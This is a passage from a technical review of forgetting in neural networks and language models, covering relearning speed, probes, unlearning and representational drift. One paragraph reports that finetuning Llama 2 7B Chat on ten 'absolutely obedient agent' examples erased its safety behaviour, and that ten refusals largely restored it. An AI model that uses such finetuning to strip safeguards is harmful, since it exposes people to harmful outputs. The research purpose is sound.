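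Zhou's main subject is a third measure, the speed of relearning. The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 measured human memory by how much faster people relearn material they seem to have forgotten. For a fair comparison, the model that never learned the material should be equally familiar with everything around it. Zhou therefore invented 576 facts, such as that the element of "Myrorak" is "zoridium", and gave Qwen2.5 1.5B one of three histories for each:

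- In the learned history, the model trained on the fact itself.
- In the control history, it saw Myrorak with a registry code and zoridium with a different name, but never the two together.
- In the wrong-answer history, it learned a different element for Myrorak.

All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts. After 100 steps, when forgetting was greatest, Zhou retrained copies of each model on one fact at a time and tested them with prompts worded differently from the training sentences. Over the first 16 updates, the log-odds of the right answer rose by 0.18 more on average in the learned history than in the control history, and the difference was positive for all three random seeds. The wrong-answer history did no better than the control, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element does not seem to explain the result.

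Facts the model had previously learned reached 90% probability about 0.69 updates sooner than facts it had never seen, which took 3.7 to 4.0 updates. This saving of about 18% is small, and Zhou had to interpolate it between tests after two and four updates. The model had also not completely forgotten the learned facts, which still had a lead of about 0.4 in log-odds when relearning began, although the speed advantage remained after two statistical adjustments for that lead. The speed advantage hardly changed between steps 50 and 250 of the stream, while the lead in the model's answers shrank and then partly recovered, so the model's current answers were a poor guide to how quickly it would relearn.

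Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, also found faster relearning after nearly complete forgetting. They trained speech recognition models on one language, then another. In models that went from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% measured when the part of the model that writes the text received shuffled input instead of the real speech. Across the study, models trained this way relearned their first language 14% faster than models with no earlier training in it learned it. They also did better than models first trained on a related language, so general practice with similar sounds does not fully explain the advantage.

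Relearning speed depends on the learning rate and the choice of control, and measuring it requires a second model with a different training history, which developers of large models seldom have. Faster relearning shows that earlier training left something useful in the weights, but not whether that is the fact itself or only a starting point from which the fact is easier to learn.

### Low scores with the knowledge intact

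A model can fail a test because it misidentifies the task, as Kotha and colleagues argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs via Implicit Inference* (2024). As Harmon and colleagues summarise it, finetuning skews the model's implicit inference about which task to do but does not erase its ability to do the old one. If that is right, a prompt that indicates the old task more clearly should restore performance on it.

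Finetuning could sharply lower a model's accuracy on an old task without changing its ability to do that task. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when it treats the prompt as the old task, and none when it treats it as the new one. If finetuning lowers the chance that it treats the prompt as the old task from 95% to 20%, accuracy falls from 90% to 19%. Accuracy would return to 90% if a different prompt raised that chance back to 95%.

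Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested a related idea by retraining. They call forgetting spurious when the model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question. In one test, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score, the percentage of harmful requests it did not answer harmfully, fell from 100% to 0%. Ten epochs on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal from the original model, raised the score to about 99%. However, ten refusals might teach any chat model to refuse, and the experiment had no comparison model without safety training.

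Their main experiment has much better control over what the model knew. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They pretrained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people.
2. In Task 0, they finetuned it to answer questions about the same people.
3. In Task 1, they finetuned it on questions and answers about 20,000 people it had never encountered.
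4. At many points along the way, they took a copy of the model, retrained it for one epoch on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. The retrained copies still scored nearly 100% at that point and 96% at the end of Task 1. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts. Zheng and colleagues tested the recovery more strictly than the fall, requiring the whole answer to be right rather than only its first token.

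This is strong evidence that a model's score can collapse while its knowledge stays intact, but the surviving knowledge came from pretraining. Task 0 trained the model to answer questions about facts it had already learned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that facts first learned during finetuning, such as sjdhf's birth, survive equally well. Zhou's invented facts are closer to this case, and the remaining benefit from learning them was far smaller.

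The distinction also matters for prevention. Zheng and colleagues found that the first training steps on Task 1 mostly undid the changes made by Task 0, and that the layers nearest the input were important in this. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44% and kept Task 1 accuracy above 99%. Mixing 20% of the old data into Task 1 raised Task 0 accuracy to 77%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment usually affects only the first few tokens of an answer, which would help explain why alignment is so easy to break and repair.

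### Benchmark results, by method and model size

Much current work measures forgetting on TRACE, a 2023 benchmark of eight tasks that models usually learn in a fixed order. The tasks include classifying central-bank statements, summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. For example, Ye, Zhuang and colleagues used it in *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (September 2026), with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

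Two other studies show how widely the results vary. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with and without replay (mixing a few examples from earlier tasks into each new stage). In *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum*, Tang, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA adapters on top of a compressed base model. All figures below are in percentage points.

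| Model and method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no replay | 50.78 | −17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1% replay | 58.33 | −5.36 |
| Qwen3 8B, no replay | 58.25 | −10.85 |
| Qwen3 8B, 1% replay | 65.89 | −3.37 |
| Llama 2 7B, one shared adapter | 42.12 | −4.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, a small adapter for each task | 30.76 | −2.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, two adapters for four tasks each | 44.78 | +1.3 |

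The Llama 3.1 figures are safer to rely on than the Qwen3 ones. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B, and its task scores are exactly 0.40 points below those of Qwen3 8B in eleven of sixteen comparisons with and without replay, which would be a strange coincidence for two separately trained models.

For Llama 3.1, a 1% budget means 50 old examples for every 5,000 new ones, shared among all the earlier tasks. This removed more than two thirds of the negative backward transfer. Nearly all of the benefit went to four tasks, including classifying central-bank statements, where the score rose from 43.69 to 69.00. Scores for code completion, meeting summaries and German news barely moved. Fifty examples cannot reteach several tasks from scratch, so this result also suggests that much of the damage from plain finetuning is to the model's readiness to use an ability. The learning accuracy implied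 by the table is 65.7 without replay and 63.0 with it, so the model with replay learned slightly less at first but finished with a higher score because it forgot less.

The Llama 2 rows show why backward transfer should not be used alone. The model forgot less with a small adapter for each task than with one shared adapter, but its final score was more than 11 points lower. The average can also hide large losses on individual tasks. When Tang and colleagues divided the tasks between two adapters at random, scores fell by 36 points on meeting summaries and 26 on one of the arithmetic tasks, but by no more than 5 on any other task.

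Comparisons of full finetuning and LoRA still give inconsistent results. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a finetuning method that shares the benchmark's name, trained models on mathematics, then medicine, then code. Full finetuning gave a higher final average than LoRA for LLaMA 2 7B (26.3 against 21.6) and Qwen3 32B (64.4 against 62.4), but a much lower one for LLaMA 3 8B (27.5 against 46.3).

Reinforcement learning has a more consistent advantage over supervised finetuning. Both *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* found that it causes less forgetting, apparently because the model learns from answers it has produced itself, which are already fairly probable under its current weights. Supervised finetuning on answers generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting. In a small synthetic task, *RL's Razor* built a set of training answers that solved the task with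 the least possible change in the model's predictions, and supervised finetuning on these could do better than reinforcement learning.

Findings on how model size affects forgetting have reversed over time. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting became worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, and suggested that larger models start with higher scores, which have further to fall. Correcting for guessing shows how strong this effect can be. On four-option questions, a model with 30% accuracy answers only about 7% correctly without guessing, compared with 60% for a model with 70% accuracy.

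Harmon and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models generally forgetting less in both specialised pretraining and instruction tuning. They compared models before and after training in nearly 30 cases, using 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, which they note is far less than research on continual learning would suggest. The largest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge. The difference in setting probably matters more than the two years between the studies. The 2023 study trained models on one narrow task after another, whereas Harmon and colleagues examined widely used models whose developers had trained them on large and varied datasets.

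Most of these results concern what models know. *CapTrack* (2026) compared thirteen earlier studies of forgetting after finetuning and found that they concentrated on stored knowledge and gave less attention to how models behave and follow instructions. Knowledge and behaviour are hard to separate in practice. Harmon and colleagues found that some models specialised for code responded to a question about a US president and then went on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

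## Whether the content of earlier stages can still be decoded

Most research on whether activations still contain the content of earlier stages comes from image classification, where a network learns to tell a few new classes apart at each stage, usually with a separate output layer per stage.

### A new probe in place of the old output layer

Davari and colleagues define representation forgetting as the difference between two probe accuracies. After the stage on task A, one freezes the network, trains a linear probe on A's training data and tests it on A's test data. After the later stages, one freezes the network again and trains a new probe on the same data. Then

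representation forgetting = probe accuracy after stage A − probe accuracy after the later stages.

Output forgetting is the same subtraction with A's original output layer, frozen at the end of stage A. Suppose that layer separates cats from dogs perfectly by the sign of h₁ − h₂. If later training only swaps the two features, the layer gets every example wrong, so output forgetting is total. Representation forgetting is still zero, because a new probe can use h₂ − h₁.

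The new probe learns from all of A's labelled training examples, so its accuracy measures how well A's labels can be predicted from the features. This can be much higher than the model's own accuracy on A without the probe.

### Early evidence

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each. They trained three types of image network on one task and then the other. They then fitted a new linear readout to each finished network's activations on images from the first task.

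| Accuracy on the first task | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 0.869 | 0.771 | 0.797 |
| After it, old output layer | 0.475 | 0.592 | 0.588 |
| After it, new linear readout | 0.802 | 0.759 | 0.790 |
| Linear readout from an untrained network | 0.447 | 0.420 | 0.543 |

The new readout recovered 83% of the lost accuracy in DenseNet, 93% in ResNet and 96% in VGG. However, it used activations from across the whole network, and it relied less on the last layers after the second task. Much of the recovered accuracy may therefore have come from earlier layers, which the second task had changed little.

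The bottom row of the table is a control that applies the readout to the random features of an untrained network. The readout reached more than half the accuracy it had on the trained networks, while guessing would score 0.20. An untrained network is a weak baseline here because a network trained only on the second task, which in the main experiment consisted of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, would also develop features that help with the first task's cats, deer and cars.

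Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment, probing one layer at a time. In a ResNet, the old output layer scored 63.6% after the second task. A probe on the last block of layers scored 85.8% before the second task and 80.1% after it, so representation forgetting was 5.7 points. In the five earlier blocks, probe accuracy rose or fell by little more than one point.

They also trained a ResNet on ten tasks of ten classes each. With the old output layer, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% after its own stage to 20.8% after the last, but a new probe still reached 64.8%. Training methods also differed less when measured by probes. Replay raised the old output layer's final score by about 40 points, to 61.3%, but the probe's score by only 11, to 76.0%. A network four times as wide did no better with its old output layer, but its probe score was nearly six points higher. They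 concluded that plain finetuning damages representations much less than the outputs suggest.

In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) applied the method to a language model. They finetuned BERT on five text classification datasets in a row, covering news, encyclopedia entries, questions and two sets of product and business reviews. Earlier work had found that such a sequence can reduce accuracy on the first task to almost zero. When Tao and colleagues froze the final model and trained a new linear layer for each dataset, average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8% across four training orders. A model trained on all five datasets together reached 78.9%.

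This contrast arises partly because the original output layer classified texts into 33 classes across all the datasets, while each new one used only the classes of its own dataset. Tao and colleagues found that after training on a new task, the activations for old texts overlapped with those for new ones, so the shared output layer assigned old texts to new classes. The classes within an old task remained separate from each other, and a probe for a single task only has to distinguish between those.

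The average may also overstate how much BERT retained, because the two review datasets share the same five labels and training on one partly repeats training on the other. Tao and colleagues did probe BERT before, during and after each task, so readers can see what it could do before it was trained on that task. They judged that it kept most of its ability to classify text from earlier tasks. New output layers also scored well above the old ones on question answering, even after long training on each task.

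### What the network could do without the stage

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, objected that a probe can score well using features the network had before it learned the task. They proposed to measure the loss as a share of what the stage had added:

relative forgetting = (accuracy after the stage − accuracy at the end) / (accuracy after the stage − accuracy before the stage).

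Suppose a probe scores 0.60 just before a stage, 0.85 right after it and 0.70 at the end of the sequence. The stage raised the score by 0.25, and 0.15 of that gain was later lost, so relative forgetting is 0.15/0.25 = 60%, even though the absolute drop looks mild.

Suppose the accuracy of the stage's own output layer, which chooses among five classes, rises from 0.20 (chance) to 0.85 and then falls to 0.46. Its drop of 0.39 is much larger than the probe's 0.15, but both drops are 60% of the gains that preceded them. The representation seems more robust only because the probe's accuracy started higher and had less to gain.

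Hess and colleagues found much the same in real networks. They divided the MiniImageNet photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each, trained a network on 19 of them in sequence, and repeated this with five different splits. For all but the first few tasks, the representation lost nearly everything that training on them had added, and so did the output. For the first few tasks, especially the first one, the representation's relative forgetting levelled off after one or two further stages.

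The exception could mean that the network preserves what it learns first. To test this, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out, then probed both networks for that task. Because the second network never trained on the task, any advantage the first network has on the probe must come from that stage of training.

| Lead over the never-trained baseline | Right after the task | After all 19 tasks |
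|---|---|---|
| First task | 0.234 | 0.001 |
| Third task | 0.151 | 0.008 |
| Fifth task | 0.119 | 0.023 |
| Ninth task | 0.153 | 0.012 |

Across the first nine tasks, the lead fell from between 0.12 and 0.23 to no more than 0.023. Almost all of what seemed to survive from the first task was therefore material that the later tasks also taught. Small leads may remain, but the errors are too large to be sure.

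This baseline can also change the conclusion of the worked example. If a network that skipped the stage but went through all the others ended at 0.69, the stage would account for only 0.01 of the final 0.70. The 40% figure would then be too high, because it includes everything above 0.60, even what the network learned in later stages.

Hess and colleagues also measured the effect of this forgetting. They saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on the combined features of all the copies, so that nothing learned along the way was lost. On a task that none of the copies had trained on, accuracy rose by 27.4% after the first stage, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary network. The combined features have many more dimensions, but the conclusion held when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions. Some training methods did better than plain finetuning. For example,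 networks trained with Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs for old tasks, kept a lead over the never-trained baseline.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, reproduced the main finding on CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet in stages and probed it for the fifth task throughout. Probe accuracy rose during that task's stage, then quickly fell to its level from before the stage. They also tested the probe on atypical training images, which networks tend to classify correctly only if they have trained on them. Accuracy on these images rose and fell in the same way, and the probe could classify many of them even with features from other tasks.

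These results change how to interpret the numbers reported by Ramasesh and colleagues and by Davari and colleagues, but don't contradict them. A probe score of 64.8% after ten tasks shows that the final features are useful for the first task. Determining how much of that usefulness comes from training on the first task requires a comparison with a network that skipped it.

Later work on image networks has tried to distinguish features that are lost from features that the old output layer has trouble reading. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) calls forgetting "shallow" if a linear probe can recover what was lost and "deep" if the classes are no longer separable. It found that replaying a few stored examples is enough to prevent deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting takes many more. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), linearly realigning the changed features restored most of the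 probe accuracy, but some of the loss remained under nearly every training method.

### Probing after unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to produce a model that matches one never trained on the removed data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several unlearning methods to remove one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from a trained ResNet, and also retrained the network from scratch without that class. They then froze each network and trained a new linear layer on it, using images from all ten classes.

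The last column below shows how much of the original model's lead over the retrained model remains. For example, the figure for SSD is (70.2 − 45.1)/(98.2 − 45.1) = 47%.

| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class, own output layer | Same, new probe | Share of the lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 2% |
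| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 47% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 56% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 72% |

All four unlearned models fail completely on the forgotten class, as the retrained one does, but the probe shows large differences between them. The probe scores 45.1% on the retrained model, which was never trained on the class, while guessing would give 10%. SCRUB's 46.0% is therefore close to the result of never training on the class, at least on this test, and doesn't show that the method left nearly half of the information behind.

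Yong and colleagues treat the probe only as a sanity check, because SCRUB's activations differed from those of retrained models on other measures. They also trained the models further on five images from the forgotten class and counted the epochs until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Of ten models that had never seen the class, seven reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs, which fits its higher probe score. But Amnesiac, with a probe score of 74.7%, didn't reach 90% in any of three attempts. SCRUB took only four or five epochs, but by then it failed on every other class, so it was probably giving the same answer for every image. Information that a probe can decode is therefore not always easy for a model to use again.

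The retrained model's score can vary widely between studies. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, also removed one class from CIFAR-10, and a probe on their retrained model reached 77.4% on that class. Three of their unlearned models scored lower, at 61.8%, 67.1% and 74.8%. With one class removed from CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored 85.2%, higher than the original model (75.0%) and all of the unlearned models.

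Gao and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods often leave the information in place, because probes recover close to the original accuracy afterwards. Their CIFAR-10 results support this for two of the methods, where the probe scored about 92.5%, 15 points above the retrained model. For others, the high score shows only that features learned from the remaining nine classes also work for the tenth. Two retrained models scored 45.1% and 77.4%, so a baseline from one study can't replace a missing baseline in another unless the network, the probe's training and the test images all match.

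### Language models trained on random answers

A pretrained language model makes the problem worse because it can already do much of what finetuning is meant to teach. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on 21 tasks, including science questions, physical common sense and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reduced every task to a choice between two answers. They first finetuned the model on the right answers, then continued training on the same questions with randomly chosen answers.

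On new questions, the model's accuracy fell to about 50% for some tasks and hardly changed for others. Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the fifth-to-last layer to judge whether an answer was correct. The probe did about equally well on the pretrained model, the finetuned model and the model trained on random answers. They concluded that the model keeps the ability even when its answers have become random.

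The evidence supports that conclusion, but we can learn little from it about the finetuning stage. If the probe did as well before finetuning as after it, finetuning added almost nothing that this probe could detect. Calculating relative forgetting would then require dividing by a number close to zero. The probe is probably decoding content from pretraining. The patterns that stayed intact in Luo and colleagues' models long after the outputs had changed also came from pretraining.

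The choice of baseline matters just as much for outputs. Zhang and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy with a "forget ratio", which compares it with the finetuned model's lead over guessing:

forget ratio = (accuracy after finetuning − accuracy after random answers) / (accuracy after finetuning − 0.5).

Suppose a model scores 70% before finetuning, 90% after it, and then 70% after training on random answers. The forget ratio is 0.20/0.40 = 50%, because the model has lost half of its accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing. Relative forgetting is measured from the pretrained model's 70%, so it is 100%, because the model has lost the whole 20-point gain from finetuning.

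### Choosing a baseline

These studies ask different questions about the same final probe score, and each question needs its own comparison.

| Question | What to compare the final probe score with |
|---|---|
| Can a linear probe read the old task's classes at all? | Chance, checked with shuffled labels |
| How much of the stage's gain is left? | Probe scores just before and just after the stage |
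| Is anything left that the other stages would not have taught? | A model that skipped this stage but went through all the others |
| Has unlearning removed the influence of the forget set? | Several models retrained without it |

Using the never-trained baseline for every stage in a sequence of six takes six extra training runs, and more if one repeats them with different random seeds. Probing just before the stage requires only a saved checkpoint, but it can't distinguish content that survived from content that later stages taught again.

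Invented facts would make it much easier to isolate what a model retains from D2. The century in which "sjdhf" was born is arbitrary, so a model can learn it only in D2. A probe of a model that skipped D2 should therefore score no better than chance on held-out names, and any accuracy above chance in the full model would reflect content from D2. The experiments described here used photographs, text categories and general questions, where a model can always get part of the answer from other training.

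### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe's score can equal the baseline even if the content is still there, since the content may not be linearly decodable. Suppose the activations for people born in an early century are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those for a late century are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for the early group and −1 for the late group. A probe with one hidden layer could learn this rule. It could also memorise more than a linear probe, so its score would need to be compared with the same baselines.

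A probe may also fail because it is applied to the wrong layer or token. Davari and colleagues found the largest losses in the last block of layers and almost none in the earlier ones, so a probe on the last layer alone would miss anything that survives only in earlier layers. In a language model, a fact about sjdhf might be readable at the end of a question about a birth date but not at the name itself, because the model may retrieve the fact only when the text requires it. A probe trained on too few examples can also fail to find the right direction.

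A training stage can leave traces in the weights that do not appear in the activations for the test inputs. Testing how quickly the model relearns that stage's content might still reveal them.

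## How activations drift during later stages

Representational drift is the change in a model's activations for fixed inputs as training continues. To measure it, one can save checkpoints before and after a later stage, pass the same inputs through both, and compare the activations. A fresh probe shows whether an old task's classes are still separable, but not how far the activations have moved. Drift differs from forgetting because a small change in activations can destroy information that a larger change might preserve.

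### Two measures of drift

Suppose X holds the activations of n inputs at one layer before the later stage, with one row per input, and Y holds the activations of the same inputs afterwards. The more direct measure is

relative change = ‖Y − X‖ / ‖X‖,

where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in X. A value of 50% means that activations have typically moved by half their own length.

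The other measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. It depends on how the inputs lie relative to each other, not on where each one is. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

One can also compute CKA by making a table for each checkpoint of the dot products between its activations on every pair of inputs, then comparing the two tables. CKA is 1 if the tables match up to an overall scale and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

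CKA doesn't change if all the activations rotate together or grow by the same factor, but it does change if some directions stretch more than others. Kornblith and colleagues rejected measures that also ignore unequal stretching, because those measures give every pair of networks the same score once a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. This would happen if a language model with 2,048 dimensions per layer were tested on a few hundred prompts.

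Take four inputs with activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and three things that later training might do to them:

| Change | Relative change | CKA | Can a new probe still tell all four apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate everything by 90 degrees | 141% | 1 | Yes |
| Add (3, 0) to every activation | 300% | 1 | Yes |
| Set the second number to zero | 71% | 0.71 | No, the last two are now identical |

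Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of activations, can miss changes that ruin a model's answers. If later training rotates the activations, CKA is still 1, but an output layer fitted before the rotation would fail after it. CKA can also be too high when there are few test inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes this bias in the usual estimator and uses a corrected one, for which a score near zero means no more agreement than chance.

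### Drift under LoRA and with an N-gram memory

Some recent language models have an N-gram memory, a large table of learned vectors that the model looks up by short runs of consecutive tokens. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compared this memory with LoRA as a place to store new knowledge, using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in its main network and 51 billion more in the table. For each token, the model looks up 16 of the table's 320 million rows and feeds them into its activations at the second of 48 layers.

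Seven stages taught the model to inflect words in Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic, with 5,000 examples each. Wu ran the sequence in three ways:

- With the N-gram memory, training changed only the table rows that the current stage's examples looked up.
- With shared LoRA, a single adapter kept training through all seven stages.
- With merged LoRA, every stage trained a new adapter, and Wu merged it into the main weights before the next stage.

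The general inputs were 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems, none of which were used for training in any stage. For these, the table shows the relative change from the original model. For the words of a learned language, it shows the change since the end of that language's stage, averaged over the first six languages. All figures are for the last token of the prompt, just before the output layer.

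| | N-gram memory | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after one stage | 25% | 46% | 45% |
| Mathematics, after seven stages | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Programming, after one stage | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Programming, after seven stages | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Learned languages, by the end | 39% | 38% | 30% |
| Rise in loss on learned languages | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |

On general inputs, drift under the N-gram memory leveled off after one stage, but under both kinds of LoRA it kept growing unevenly. For example, drift under merged LoRA peaked at 76% on mathematics after the fifth stage.

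The N-gram memory's drift stayed level because its changes largely cancelled out. If seven changes are all perpendicular to one another, the squared length of their total equals the sum of their squared lengths. On mathematics, the squared total was 15% of that sum for the N-gram memory, compared with 41% for merged LoRA and 56% for shared LoRA. *Delta N-gram* (2026), a follow-up study, adds that general inputs can drift only if they look up rows that training has changed, and that these are probably the rows for templates and formatting. If every example updates such a row, it may change early and then settle.

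General drift predicted the model's performance poorly. Merged LoRA moved the mathematics activations by 64%, but accuracy on those problems rose from 55.5% to 73.4%. Under shared LoRA, accuracy fell to 25.0%. Much of both changes came from the format of the answers, because the number of responses without a readable final answer fell from 56 to 33 under merged LoRA and rose to 96 under shared LoRA. Merged LoRA also had lower CKA similarity to the original model than shared LoRA (0.13 against 0.37), despite its higher accuracy.

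General drift did not predict forgetting either. The N-gram memory changed activations on general inputs the least, but it forgot the learned languages as much as shared LoRA did. The words of different languages appear in the same prompt template, so later stages rewrite table rows that earlier languages also use. The N-gram memory also learned less. Right after the Navajo stage, it inflected 6 of 64 test words correctly, compared with 23 for each kind of LoRA.

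Forgetting was more closely related to drift on inputs in the learned languages. The rank correlation between this drift and the rise in loss was 0.85 across the 18 combinations of six languages and three methods. On Llama 3 8B, to which Wu added an initially empty table, the correlation was 0.71.

However, the two languages learned first, Northern Sami and Navajo, had gone through the most further training, and they had most of the largest values for both drift and forgetting. Without them, the correlation between drift and forgetting in the published figures for the Qwen model is only about 0.50 over the remaining 12 combinations. The experiments used one order of languages and one random seed, so it's hard to tell whether drift helps much in predicting forgetting once the number of later stages is known. The methods also differed in their number of trainable parameters, though they used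 the same data.

There is a good reason to expect some relation. The output layer was frozen, so the model's predictions could change only if the activations did. A token's score is the dot product of its output embedding u with the activation, plus a constant in some models. If later training moves the activation by e, the lead of the right token y over a competitor c becomes

new lead = old lead + (u_y − u_c)·e.

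Movement perpendicular to u_y − u_c doesn't affect this lead, however large it is, but even a small movement along u_y − u_c can reverse the choice. Measuring only the size of the drift leaves out its direction.

*DLLM-JEPA* (2026) reports a case where more drift accompanied less forgetting. It finetuned masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, with an extra training objective for their internal representations. After training on school mathematics, activations on Wikipedia text had drifted up to 3.6 times as far from the original model's as after ordinary finetuning. Yet across three finetuning tasks, the extra objective reduced forgetting of this kind of text by 43% to 58%. The additional drift was much smaller on tasks other than mathematics.

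Activations may also keep changing while performance stays stable. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained a recurrent network, which processes its input one time step at a time, on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence. Performance on learned tasks was mostly stable, but the activations continued to drift. The timing of each unit's activity changed more than its average level.

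### Mapping new activations back to old ones

If later training has only rotated or stretched the activations, a linear map should be able to undo the change. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues tested this in *Lost or Hidden?* with image networks of the ResNet-18 type. They passed an old task's training images through the network right after that task (h_old) and again after later tasks (h_new), then chose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

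‖W h_new + b − h_old‖².

They applied the map to the new activations of test images and compared the result with the old activations. In the four-input example, such a map would reverse the rotation exactly, but no map could separate the two inputs whose activations had become identical.

An average error wouldn't show which parts of the representation had come back, so the study also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. One feature in the study responded to penguins and another to brown, furry objects.

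Filus and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the old activations and kept it fixed, so that the same features could be tracked through later training. They counted a feature as active if it exceeded its average strength on at least 5% of the old task's images. An active feature could then have five outcomes:

- Retained: it is still active in the new activations.
- Seemingly deleted: it is no longer active in them.
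- Recovered: it was seemingly deleted, but returns after the linear map.
- Decodable: it doesn't return, but a linear classifier trained on the new activations can still predict, better than not at all, which images used to trigger it.
- Lost: it doesn't return, and the classifier never correctly identifies an image that used to trigger it.

They compared plain finetuning with three methods that reduce forgetting. Hess and colleagues also tested the first, Learning without Forgetting (LwF). Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. DER++ replays stored examples along with the network's earlier outputs for them. The accuracies below are for the first of two CIFAR-10 tasks. The other columns summarise results from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs.

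| Method | Accuracy right after the first task | After the second task | Features seemingly deleted | How well a classifier could predict them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 93.3% | 66.9% | Most | Less well |
| EWC | 72.3% | 46.1% | Most | Better |
| LwF | 91.4% | 90.8% | Fewer | Better |
| DER++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | Fewer | Less well |

Output accuracy did not always reflect the state of the features. EWC lost 26 points of accuracy, about as much as plain finetuning, but the features that had dropped out were easier to predict from its activations. DER++ protected the outputs much better than EWC but left these features harder to predict.

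The linear map recovered many features under every method. With LwF on Tiny ImageNet, almost none were still missing after the map was applied. In a sequence of ten tasks, more features went missing as training went on, and the map reversed somewhat less of the change under plain finetuning, EWC and DER++. A three-layer nonlinear map did no better overall and recovered at most three more features, so the drift that these maps could reverse seems to have been linear.

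No feature counted as lost, but the criterion for loss was extremely strict. A feature counted as "decodable" if a classifier made even one correct positive prediction for it, and some decodable features were hard to predict. Filus and colleagues accept that partial losses can amount to forgetting in practice.

The experiment also lacked a never-trained baseline, so although it shows that much of the drift is reversible, it doesn't show how much of the recovered material depended on training on the old task. The results may not apply to language models, whose activations differ from token to token.

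### Fast loss of output, slow loss of representations

Luo and colleagues measured when, during finetuning, drift begins to damage the information about an earlier stage. They used an artificial grammar in which every hidden structure is known.

Each sequence in the grammar starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, each of those is replaced with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The main experiment used 24 symbols at each level, and each could turn into any of six pairs, which worked like synonyms. No two symbols shared a pair, so the tokens determined all the hidden symbols above them.

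Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and finetuned the model on sequences that used only the other three, for up to ten million steps. The finetuning data contained no new rules, and nothing explicitly penalised the deleted ones. They followed three quantities:

1. They had the model write its own sequences and counted how often it used deleted rules. The share fell quickly from one half to almost zero, starting with the rules closest to the tokens and ending with those at the top of the hierarchy.
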